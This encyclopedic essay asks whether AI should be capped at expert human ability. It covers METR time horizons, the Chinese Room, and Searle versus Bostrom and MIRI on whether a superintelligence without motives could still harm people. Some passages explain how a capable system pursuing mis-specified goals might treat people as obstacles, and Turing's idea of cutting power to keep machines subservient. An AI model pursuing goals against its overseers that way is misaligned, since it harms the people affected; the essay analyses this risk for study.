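# Should AI be limited to tasks that human experts can perform?

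## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to machines that do work for which people need thought and to the branch of computing that builds them. People did much of this work first. In 2018 US regulators authorized IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, a job that eye specialists do every day. By contrast, AlphaFold, a system from the company Google DeepMind, predicts the shape into which a protein folds from the sequence of chemical units that make it up. Biologists can establish a protein's shape in the laboratory, often over months or years, but none can work it out from the sequence by thought alone.

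Some people hold that AI should do only what human experts can already do, and do it no better, because people can then follow the work and correct it. Others think human ability is an arbitrary place to stop. AlphaFold is a difficult case for the first group, since biologists find it very useful and it is hard to say what harm it does. How difficult depends on which rule they have in mind. There are at least four possible rules, and they are defined using a few terms for levels of ability.

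### Levels of ability

Narrow AI does one kind of task, while general AI handles most intellectual tasks and can learn new ones. Other terms describe how well a system performs. A system is at expert level on a task when it performs as well as a skilled human professional in the field, and superhuman when it performs better than any human. A system can be superhuman at one task without being capable at others; a pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division but can do almost nothing else.

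The gap between expert and superhuman performance is larger than it may sound. A chess program that plays like an ordinary grandmaster is at expert level, but it has to beat the world champion before it is superhuman. Limiting AI to what an expert can do is therefore stricter than limiting it to what the best human can do, and much stricter in fields where a few people are far better than their competent colleagues.

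Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found several definitions in use among AI developers, but describes the typical one as a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Guy Zidkia, a software executive whom Giella interviewed, stressed that the superiority must extend over many disciplines. AlphaFold fails that test completely, superhuman as it is. ("Strong AI", a phrase that often turns up in the same debates, has stood for several different claims and is no use as the name of a level.)

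US federal documents are no longer a guide to what these terms mean. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official correspondence, websites and reports. The order changes only the name, so the new term, taken literally, covers even the spam filter on a government mail server. In early December, Giella found that some agencies were still using "AI".

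The order leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), but it could affect future laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, which put the deadline near the end of November. If Congress later banned "superintelligence", the ban would cover machines far beyond the best humans under the usual meaning among researchers, but it would cover every chatbot and chess program in the country under the order's meaning.

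### Four forms of the limit

"AI should do only what experts can do" could mean limiting which kinds of task AI performs, how well it performs them, how wide a range of tasks a single system covers, or how far machines may get ahead of people.

| Limit | Rule | Permits, for example | Forbids, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task limit | AI may do only kinds of task that some human expert can perform | Reading retinal photographs, even with fewer errors than any eye specialist | Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence |
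| Performance limit | AI may do a task no better than an expert does it | Reading retinal photographs about as accurately as a specialist | Playing chess better than a grandmaster |
| Breadth limit | No single system may reach expert level or above across many fields at once | AlphaFold, or a chess program that beats everyone | One assistant that works at expert level in law, medicine and engineering |
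| Relative limit | AI may exceed people, but only by a set distance, which can change over time | If the margin is a fifth fewer errors than the best specialists make: a program that makes a tenth fewer | Under the same margin: a program that makes half as many |

The performance limit forbids everything the task limit forbids, because any success at a task no expert can do exceeds what experts can do. It also forbids some things the task limit allows. The task limit allows a calculator, for example, because people can do long division, but a strict performance limit would ban it because no accountant matches its speed or accuracy. Presumably nobody wants to ban calculators, so anyone who proposes a performance limit has to specify which tasks it covers and what counts as "better".

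Speed makes a limit on performance hard to define. AI agents are programs that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete. If an agent writes the same code as an expert in a fifth of the time, a limit that counts only the quality of the code permits it, but one that counts output per day does not.

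The breadth limit permits AlphaFold, which the task limit and the performance limit both forbid. People who favour a breadth limit worry about a single system that combines many skills, and AlphaFold has only one. The breadth limit also forbids an assistant that works in enough fields, even if it does nothing that experts cannot do and so satisfies the other two rules. The rules therefore cannot all be ranked on a single scale from lenient to strict, and a person can consistently support one and reject another.

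A relative limit, unlike the others, needs a unit for measuring the distance between AI and human performance. For diagnosis, that unit can be the number of errors. It is much less clear what "twenty percent beyond the best human" would mean for writing a legal brief, and even less clear for a task that no human can do, because there is no human score to start from.

### Expert tasks as practical advice

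Builders of AI systems worked within a similar limit for practical reasons long before anyone proposed one for safety. In the 1970s and 1980s, many of them worked on expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by applying many if-then rules. A programmer called a knowledge engineer asked a specialist how they would decide a case, wrote the answer as rules, ran the program on more cases, and went back to the specialist whenever it made a mistake.

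MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford University in the 1970s, helped doctors choose antibiotics in this way. One of its rules was roughly as follows: if a bacterium is gram-positive (it holds a certain laboratory stain), is round and grows in clumps, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is a staphylococcus. The program's medical knowledge consisted of several hundred such rules, drawn from specialists in infectious disease.

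Someone who builds a system by interviewing experts can't build one for a problem that nobody can solve, because there is nobody to interview. Donald Waterman's *A Guide to Expert Systems* (1986) therefore advised readers to choose tasks for which experts exist, agree on the solutions and can explain their methods. The last condition is stricter than limiting AI to tasks that human experts can perform. Many people can recognize a face, but hardly anyone can explain how, so face recognition was a poor choice for an expert system even though humans do it well.

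This was a rule about feasibility. Someone who ignored it in 1985 endangered nobody, but the project failed because there was nothing to put in the program. A safety rule applies to projects that would succeed but could harm other people. The two rules can cover much the same tasks for unrelated reasons, and only the feasibility rule depends on how the system is built. Once builders could train systems on data, they no longer needed an expert who could explain the work. AlphaFold's developers trained it on protein structures that laboratories had already measured, even though nobody knew how to work out a protein's shape from its sequence. The feasibility rule no longer applied, so it can't justify a limit on AI today.

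The advice also never limited programs to the level of the experts who supplied the rules. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatments for ten cases of meningitis. They rated 65 percent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five Stanford faculty members. This was a small test of one program, but its builders regarded the result as a success.

In the old practice, the specialist who supplied the rules could also tell when the program's answer was wrong. This matters for safety because AI whose work no specialist can follow may leave people without that check. Much of the modern case for a limit starts from this concern.

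### Where AI stands in December 2026

The most widely cited measure of how AI compares with skilled people is METR's time horizon. To find it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task, normally six times. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a human. In symbols, with *t* for the human time, *h* for the horizon and *b* for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

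chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so the horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. With a horizon of two hours, and *b* set at 1 for simplicity, the agent would complete four-hour tasks a third of the time and half-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. People often misread the horizon as the length of time the agent can work alone.

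*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) therefore used new, harder tasks, and reported on 20 November that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

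The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects METR's estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but an error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then correspond to a true horizon of anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

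Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is tenfold. A relative limit written in multiples of human time could therefore allow a larger step in difficulty for some tasks than for others.

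These figures come mainly from software work with clear criteria for success. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at these tasks too. On the design task, METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

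How far the horizons apply to paid work is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal reports that the companies' horizons were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

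Such a gap can arise even if METR measured well. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that the people it times have about as much context for each task as a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project might need minutes for what takes an outsider hours, and a comparison with that employee would give the same AI a much shorter time horizon. "Expert level" therefore depends partly on which expert is meant, and anyone writing the phrase into law would have to specify that.

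The scale also has no natural place for a task that no person could finish in any amount of time, because its unit is human working time. This matters for the question of a limit because AI has begun to do such tasks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of one of its general models, includes a demonstration of a completed Form 1040, the US income tax return, which is routine work for an accountant. OpenAI reports that the same model also scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and helped to solve long-standing open problems.

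IDx-DR and AlphaFold are separate products, so a regulator could license one and ban the other. A general model can be given both a tax return and an open problem, so a regulator who wanted to allow the first task and forbid the second would have to separate permitted from forbidden uses within a single system.

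## What "strong AI" claims, and what each claim implies for a limit

The phrase "strong AI" has at least three meanings. Philosophers usually use it for the claim that a computer running the right program has a mind and understands (the mind claim). Outside philosophy, it more often refers to the claim that a machine can do any intellectual task a human can (the capability claim). Some people also use it for the claim that machines can go well beyond the best humans (the surpassing claim).

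Confusing these claims leads to bad arguments. The Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (1999) described "strong-AI advocates" who thought that nobody could prevent the emergence of super-intelligent machines. It then presented an argument by the philosopher John Searle as a "devastating" reply. But Searle had argued that computers do not understand anything. Even if he was right, machines that understand nothing might still outperform everyone, and preventing them might still be impossible.

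### Searle's definition and the Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished "strong" from "weak" AI, two views of what computers contribute to the study of the mind. According to weak AI, which Searle did not object to, the computer is a powerful tool for stating and testing theories of the mind more precisely. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", and such programs also explain how people think. Neither view is about how well a machine performs.

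His main target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate it, they will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI thought it literally understood the story.

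Searle tested this idea by imagining that he did the program's work himself, in a language he could not read:

1. He is in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first batch by shape alone.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
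4. Unknown to him, the first batch holds the background information, the second is a story and the third is a list of questions. The symbols he hands back are the answers, and the English rules are the program.
5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
6. He still does not understand a word of Chinese.

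In the room, Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program. If running the program were enough for understanding, he would understand Chinese. He doesn't, so he concluded that running the program is not enough, and that Schank's computer understood nothing either.

The best known of the replies Searle got from AI researchers is the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Similarly, a computer can take cube roots even though its processor can't do so on its own. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The man would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

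This answer assumes that if anything inside a man understands Chinese, the man does too. Some defenders of the systems reply denied this. They thought a man who had memorized the rules would contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the Chinese subsystem would know only which squiggle follows which. That may be true, but it is the point in dispute, so he can't use it as an argument.

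Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig think Searle's Chinese room persuades only people who already doubted that a program could understand. They point out in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in the second edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003), that one could look at a collection of brain cells in the same way and wonder where the mind is. This seems a fair criticism, because Searle showed that good answers do not prove understanding, but not that the right program could never produce it.

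He also accepted that machines can think, and he regarded people as thinking machines. He allowed that an artificial brain could think too if it had the same causal powers as a human one. He denied only that a program is enough by itself. So even if the mind claim is false, engineers might one day build a mind by other means.

### Performance without understanding

Russell and Norvig give "weak" and "strong" slightly different meanings. Their weak AI hypothesis is that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and their strong AI hypothesis is that machines that do so are actually thinking. They write that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and don't care about the strong one. "Weak AI" has since also become a common name for narrow AI. In Russell and Norvig's sense, though, a machine that surpassed every human at every task would still be weak AI if it had no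 mind.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* likewise separates the question of whether machines can think at all from whether they can reach or surpass the human level. The answers can differ. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, yet Searle has argued that it did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of the board, the moves or anything else. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, made the general point in a 2014 letter to The New York Review of Books, writing that ordinary digital devices outperform people at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster".

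Something with a mind can also perform badly. Searle considered it natural to credit dogs with mental states, yet a pocket calculator is better than a dog at arithmetic. A machine with a dog's mind would have one of the things that make people special, but it wouldn't be an expert at anything. Searle could also understand stories in German, though less well than in English, so he might have made mistakes that a German reader would notice. In the Chinese Room, he makes no mistakes even though he doesn't understand Chinese.

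The chess and dog examples show that the mind claim and superhuman performance are logically independent, but they don't rule out a connection in practice. Perhaps a machine can play chess without consciousness but would need it to match people at everything. If so, the capability claim could be true only if machines could be conscious.

Searle's view of one thought experiment implies that a machine with no consciousness could do everything that a person does. In the experiment, which Russell and Norvig describe, surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with electronic devices that have the same inputs and outputs. Searle wrote in 1992 that the person's conscious experience would shrink to nothing while their outward behaviour stayed the same. Russell and Norvig find this hard to accept, because it would mean that consciousness has no effect on behaviour. They think it more likely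 that the electronic brain would be conscious.

A regulator can enforce a limit without settling whether a system has a mind, because all four forms of the limit concern what the system does, which people can measure. Those measurements can't establish that the system has a mind.

### From "can" to "should"

Once the mind claim is out of the way, the argument for building machines that go beyond people can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

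1. Machines can do whatever human minds do.
2. Human ability is not the maximum.
3. More ability would be good.

So machines should aim higher than people.

Premise (1) is ambiguous. If "whatever human minds do" includes understanding, the premise requires machines to have minds, and Searle's argument is an objection to one way of building them. If it means only completing the tasks that people complete, the premise is the capability claim, and Searle's argument does not affect it. The argument that contains premise (1) needs only the second reading. For a single task it needs less than that, since AlphaFold outperformed biologists at predicting protein shapes without being able to do the rest of a biologist's job.

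People who want a limit also rely on the first two premises, since banning machines that surpass people would have little point if nobody could build them. In a 1951 talk that Wilks (2019) quotes, Alan Turing reasoned that a machine that can think might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" He suggested that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel greatly humbled. Turing called the prospect a danger that could cause anxiety, while an enthusiast could start from the same two premises and call it an opportunity.

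The disagreement is therefore about premise (3), that more ability would be good. Whether it would be depends partly on what people mean by ability. *Philosophy of AI* (Müller, 2025) cites a common definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By that definition, a more intelligent machine is better at reaching its goals, whatever they are. A program that is better than any chemist at finding molecules that bind to a protein could help a drug company find a medicine or a terrorist find a poison. A defense of premise (3) therefore has to address who will use the machine, what they'll use it for and how reliably it will do what they want.

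The premise could also be true of some tasks and false of others. Someone might welcome superhuman prediction of protein shapes and oppose superhuman hacking. That would be a good reason to restrict hacking, but not to set the limit at the human level, since a program that hacks as well as an ordinary expert may already be too dangerous to release. Rejecting premise (3) is therefore not enough to justify a limit at the human level. Supporters of that limit also have to show that something important changes at about that level, such as people losing the ability to check the work.

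Near the end of their chapter, Russell and Norvig turn from whether AI can be developed to whether it should be. They write that if AI's effects are more likely to be negative than positive, researchers have a moral responsibility to redirect their work. The possible harms they list include lost jobs, lost privacy and the end of the human race. Taken literally, their test is too weak for the last of these. A technology with a 90 percent chance of doing good and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would pass, but most people would want to stop it. A better test weighs the size of each effect as well as its probability.

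Some enthusiasts skip premise (3). The advocates in the Los Angeles Times article typically argued that computer power was growing too fast for anyone to stop super-intelligent machines, and they dismissed people's revulsion as "species chauvinism". If nobody can stop such machines, a limit is pointless, but that doesn't make the machines good. Supporters of a limit can answer this argument by showing how to enforce one. The charge of chauvinism is aimed at people who value human superiority for its own sake, and it doesn't apply to those who want a limit because they fear that more capable machines would hurt people.

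### Does a machine need motives to be dangerous?

In 2014 Searle used his view of the mind to dismiss one of these fears in "What Your Computer Can't Know", published in The New York Review of Books. The essay reviews *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Searle argues, roughly, that a superintelligence would need a real motive to set out to destroy people, but only conscious beings have real motives, and computers are not conscious. He concludes that superintelligent computers that rise up and kill everyone are "not a real danger".

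This rests on a distinction, which Searle explained in his reply to Floridi's letter, between features that exist whatever anyone thinks and features that exist only relative to an observer. A conscious person has information in the first sense. A book, a computer or a temperature gauge has it only in a derivative sense, which depends on conscious minds. Searle thought the same was true of a computer's intelligence and motives. In his view, its designers make it behave as if it had a psychology, but it doesn't really have one.

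The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) found this persuasive. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, a post for people who try to do as much good as they can, Forumite (2022) worried that if Searle was right, many of them might be wasting a lot of time and energy on AI.

Searle conceded, though, that behaviour is enough for many purposes, since nobody cares whether a computer that flies a plane is conscious. He also found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. So even on his view, a machine's abilities can make it a more dangerous weapon, and a government could limit those abilities for the same reason it limits explosives.

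Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, argued against Searle that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour and that malice is irrelevant to much of it. Google, for example, put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe, although nobody thought the cars might be malicious. Hibbard also objected to Searle's remark that behaviour is "irrelevant" if the inner processes are wrong. This objection is less convincing, because Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain that does what a real one does, and that project depends on getting the inner processes right.

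The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied more fully in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). It points out that Bostrom had never relied on consciousness. His book defines superintelligence without taking a position on conscious experience, and a footnote adds that whether such a machine could have "true intentionality" (thoughts that are really about something) seems irrelevant to his concerns. Bostrom worries about a machine that is very good at planning and at predicting the results of its actions. If its goals differ even slightly from what people want, it may treat people as obstacles or resources.

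MIRI also quotes Stuart Russell's explanation of how this can happen without malice. If a system optimizes *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often set the others to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalize this. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be terrible. For example, a system told to maximize a farm's harvest, with no instructions about the river beside it, might drain the river.

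One of MIRI's examples is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code. The code had no motives, so the case is good evidence that machines can do great harm without them. It is weak evidence that more ability means more danger, because the code was fast but not expert at trading. A rule against exceeding expert judgment would not have stopped it.

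MIRI's chess example connects ability with danger. Suppose you are trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls the opposing pieces, and a robotic knight will crush you if you lose. You would not care whether Deep Blue is conscious, but you would care a great deal about how well it plays, because you might beat a bad chess program.

The replies are right on the main point, because Searle's argument removes the fear of a hateful machine and Bostrom's case never depended on one. But a competent machine is dangerous only if it is also pursuing something harmful and is in a position to act on it, and how likely that is is a separate question. MIRI also conceded that a machine might need something like human consciousness to match people at planning and at understanding other minds. If so, a limit would have to take the machine's interests into account.

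### Could a limit wrong the machine?

The mind claim, if true, could mean that a limit helps or harms machines as well as humans. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral standing in European and other traditions depends partly on inward states of mind. You might be able to betray a machine with a mind or cause it pain, which you can't do to a calculator.

Having a mind in Searle's sense would not by itself entitle a machine to strong moral protection. His strong AI is about understanding, and a machine might understand a story about pain without being able to feel any. On most views, such a machine would deserve much less protection than a being that suffers. Some philosophers, however, think that a being with goals of its own can matter morally even if it is not conscious.

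Even if a machine matters morally, a developer doesn't seem to wrong anybody by building an expert-level mind instead of a more capable one, because the more capable mind doesn't exist and the expert-level one has lost nothing. Parents likewise do not wrong a child by failing to have a genius instead. Removing abilities from a mind that already has them is much harder to defend, because it resembles injuring a person. Leaving the abilities intact but forbidding the machine to use them restricts its freedom, but societies also restrict people's freedom when they have a good enough reason.

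In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest judging such restrictions by asking whether they would be acceptable for humans in a similar situation. This test rests on the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. For instance, if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, governments would probably restrict reproduction, so it may be acceptable to restrict how fast digital minds copy themselves.

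A general performance limit does badly on this test, because hardly anyone would support a law that forbade talented people to outperform the average professional. A limit on only dangerous abilities would do better, since many countries already restrict who may work with explosives or deadly viruses.

Whether a limit makes the machine's life worse depends on what makes a life go well. If well-being is pleasure, an expert-level mind can have as much of it as a superhuman one. If well-being is getting what one wants, the limit hurts only a mind that wants to exceed it. Shulman and Bostrom note that developers could build minds with very modest desires, such as for someone to press a red button at least once. But some philosophers think that knowledge and achievement are good in themselves. On their view, a limit could deprive a machine of something valuable even if it never complained.

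A developer might try to avoid the problem by building a mind that wants to stay at expert level. Shulman and Bostrom see a possible objection to designing minds to agree to an arrangement. Few people object when parents teach their children to respect certain rules, but many more would object if parents genetically engineered their children to want to obey them.

### Minds that matter more than ours

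There may also be moral reasons not to build certain minds. Shulman and Bostrom use "super-beneficiary" for a being far more efficient than any human at turning resources into well-being, and "super-patient" for one with a higher moral status than humans have, if that is possible. Either could have stronger claims than people to food, energy or money. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year. That is 120 times as much life from the same energy, which is a powerful argument for giving it to the digital minds when there isn't enough for everyone.

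This could be bad for people even if every machine behaved perfectly. If a government paid everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds qualified and multiplied quickly, the payment might have to fall until humans could no longer live on it. Digital minds with equal political rights could also outvote humans. On similar grounds, the philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that humans have a moral reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would dominate their own.

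Other people see super-beneficiaries as a great opportunity. If it is good to create happy lives, then a world full of extremely happy minds would be enormously valuable, and failing to create it would be a terrible loss. People who think morality concerns only those who already exist would disagree, but a strict version of their view also implies that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise. If digital minds made the world vastly richer, they could have 99.99 percent of the resources, and humans could live very well on the remaining 0.01 percent. The hard part would be ensuring that neither side later took the other's share.

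A limit on *ability* would do little about any of this. A digital mind no better at its job than an average accountant could be a super-beneficiary if it was cheap to run and could feel intense pleasure, and none of the four limits would forbid it. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but their first reason for expecting them is that digital minds could become very numerous. A large population of ordinary minds can outweigh humanity even if none of them is superior to a human. Someone with Agar's concern should therefore want a limit on how many digital minds there are, or on what resources they can claim.

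Ability would matter more for super-patients, beings with a higher moral status than humans. Some philosophers think that moral status depends on psychological capacities, and a machine could have these to a superhuman degree. A performance limit might keep machines from reaching that higher status, but only if the capacities that determine moral status also affect how well a machine does expert work.

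In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. His main reason is that nobody has a good theory of consciousness or suffering, so developers could create suffering without realizing it and then copy it as easily as any other software. He wanted researchers to use the time to work out which kinds of artificial experience, if any, are acceptable. The ban could end early or continue past 2050, depending on what they found.

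Metzinger's moratorium and an expert-level limit would forbid different machines. The moratorium would forbid building a machine that suffers like a mouse, even if it could do nothing useful. It would allow a superhuman chess program, assuming that chess programs feel nothing. The moratorium's weakness is the phrase "knowingly risks". If running the right program is enough to produce consciousness, the ban might cover a good deal of ordinary AI research, while someone who agrees with Searle could say that software alone carries no such risk. Regulators would have to take a side in an unsettled philosophical dispute. An expert-level limit avoids that difficulty, but it does nothing to prevent machines from suffering.

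| Claim | What follows for a limit if it is true | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Mind claim: the right program has a mind | A limit may affect the machine's own interests and has to be fair to it | Software alone creates nobody whom a limit could wrong, but it can be just as dangerous |
| Capability claim: machines can do any intellectual task a human can | Machines could reach expert level in every field, so a breadth limit would have a great deal to forbid | Some tasks stay with people without any rule, though machines may still be superhuman at others |
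| Surpassing claim, applied to most fields: machines can go well beyond the best humans | A limit would forbid machines that people could otherwise build, and the case for it depends on whether more ability would be good | A limit set at the level of the best humans would change little, but one set at expert level would still forbid machines that beat ordinary experts |

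## Whether machine ability has reason to stop at the human level

Limiting AI to the level of human experts would make a difference only on tasks where machines can outperform them. The best chess programs already outperform every human at chess, as AlphaFold does at predicting protein structures. But several thinkers have argued that machines cannot do other kinds of expert work, and if they are right, the limit would matter in only a few fields.

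### Experts who stop using rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, predicted a ceiling for the expert systems of the 1980s. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, an essay that dates from 1986, argued that people do not become experts by learning more and more rules. They start with rules and gradually stop using them, in five stages:

| Stage | How the person decides | A driver | A chess player |
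|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules about features that anyone can recognize | Shifts to second gear at ten miles an hour | Exchanges pieces whenever the captured ones are worth more |
| Advanced beginner | Adds maxims about things learned from examples | Shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | Attacks a weakened king's side |
| Competent | Chooses a plan, which determines what to ignore | Concludes that the car is leaving the freeway too fast, then chooses whether to brake | Decides to attack the king and accepts weaknesses elsewhere |
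| Proficient | Sees at once what to achieve, but works out how | Feels that the car is too fast for a wet curve, then decides how much to slow down | Sees that it is time to attack, then calculates the moves |
| Expert | Sees at once what to do | Slows down without deciding to | Sees the best move, often within seconds |

Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, add a sixth stage, mastery, which only highly motivated people reach.

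On this account, a knowledge engineer who asks experts for their rules gets the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use. A program that applies those rules quickly and without mistakes will beat a beginner, but the brothers thought it would be "at best competent" because it lacks the expert's experience of how tens of thousands of situations turned out.

Stuart Dreyfus had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own. The experiment shows that strong players can play well without conscious calculation, but not that they use no rules. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, thought that experts' rules run automatically, like the steps of tying a shoe.

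Feigenbaum's interviews support the brothers' view better. When he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would agree, then add that the rule stops being true once you have seen enough cases. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala cites a case from the psychologist Gary Klein in which a fire lieutenant had similar trouble explaining himself. The lieutenant ordered his crew out of a burning house because something felt wrong, and the floor then collapsed into a basement fire he hadn't known about. At first he credited extrasensory perception. He worked out only in a later interview that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire.

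The brothers' ceiling was too low as a forecast, even for programs that do not learn. MYCIN had already matched Stanford faculty in a small 1979 test. The brothers' example of a stalled program was Arthur Samuel's checkers player, which once beat a state champion and then lost six games to him by mail. In 2007 the developers of a later checkers program, Chinook, proved that it could no longer lose. Chinook and Deep Blue surpassed human experts without a master's intuition, mainly by searching through far more sequences of moves than a person can.

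Most of today's leading systems learn from examples rather than from experts' stated rules. In another essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted the AI researchers who manipulated symbols with a rival school that modelled the brain and studied learning. Modern neural networks come from the rival school. They adjust themselves over a huge number of cases until they can tell the cases apart, which is close to what the brothers thought human experts do. Their account of skill has held up fairly well, but it gave reason to expect a ceiling only for programs made from experts' rules. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had already accused Dreyfus of generalizing too far, complaining that when Dreyfus could not imagine how one algorithm would work, he concluded that no algorithm could do the job.

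The brothers also held that nobody gets beyond competence without emotional involvement, such as feeling a mistake in the pit of the stomach. Neural networks now play better chess than any human, so either involvement is unnecessary for expert performance or the networks have something like it. We can't tell from their results which is true, or whether a network understands chess.

### Gödel's theorem

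The Oxford philosopher John Lucas looked to mathematics for a limit on machine ability. His paper *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) relied on a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system S with enough arithmetic has a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved G, it could also prove that it had proved G, which contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true.

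Lucas's argument then runs as follows:

1. A machine that produces theorems of arithmetic works like some formal system S, because one could write down its starting assumptions and its operations as axioms and rules.
2. If S is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce.
3. A human can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the human can do something that the machine cannot, and the human mind is not that machine.

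Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence of its own.

The weak step is (3). A human can see only that G is true *if S is consistent*, and a machine that runs S can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the human has to know that S is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that no such system can prove its own consistency, so if people are formal systems, they can't prove theirs either. Lucas answered that people treat their contradictions as mistakes to correct, whereas a truly inconsistent machine could prove anything. That is a reason to think that people are roughly consistent, but the argument requires certainty that they are fully consistent.

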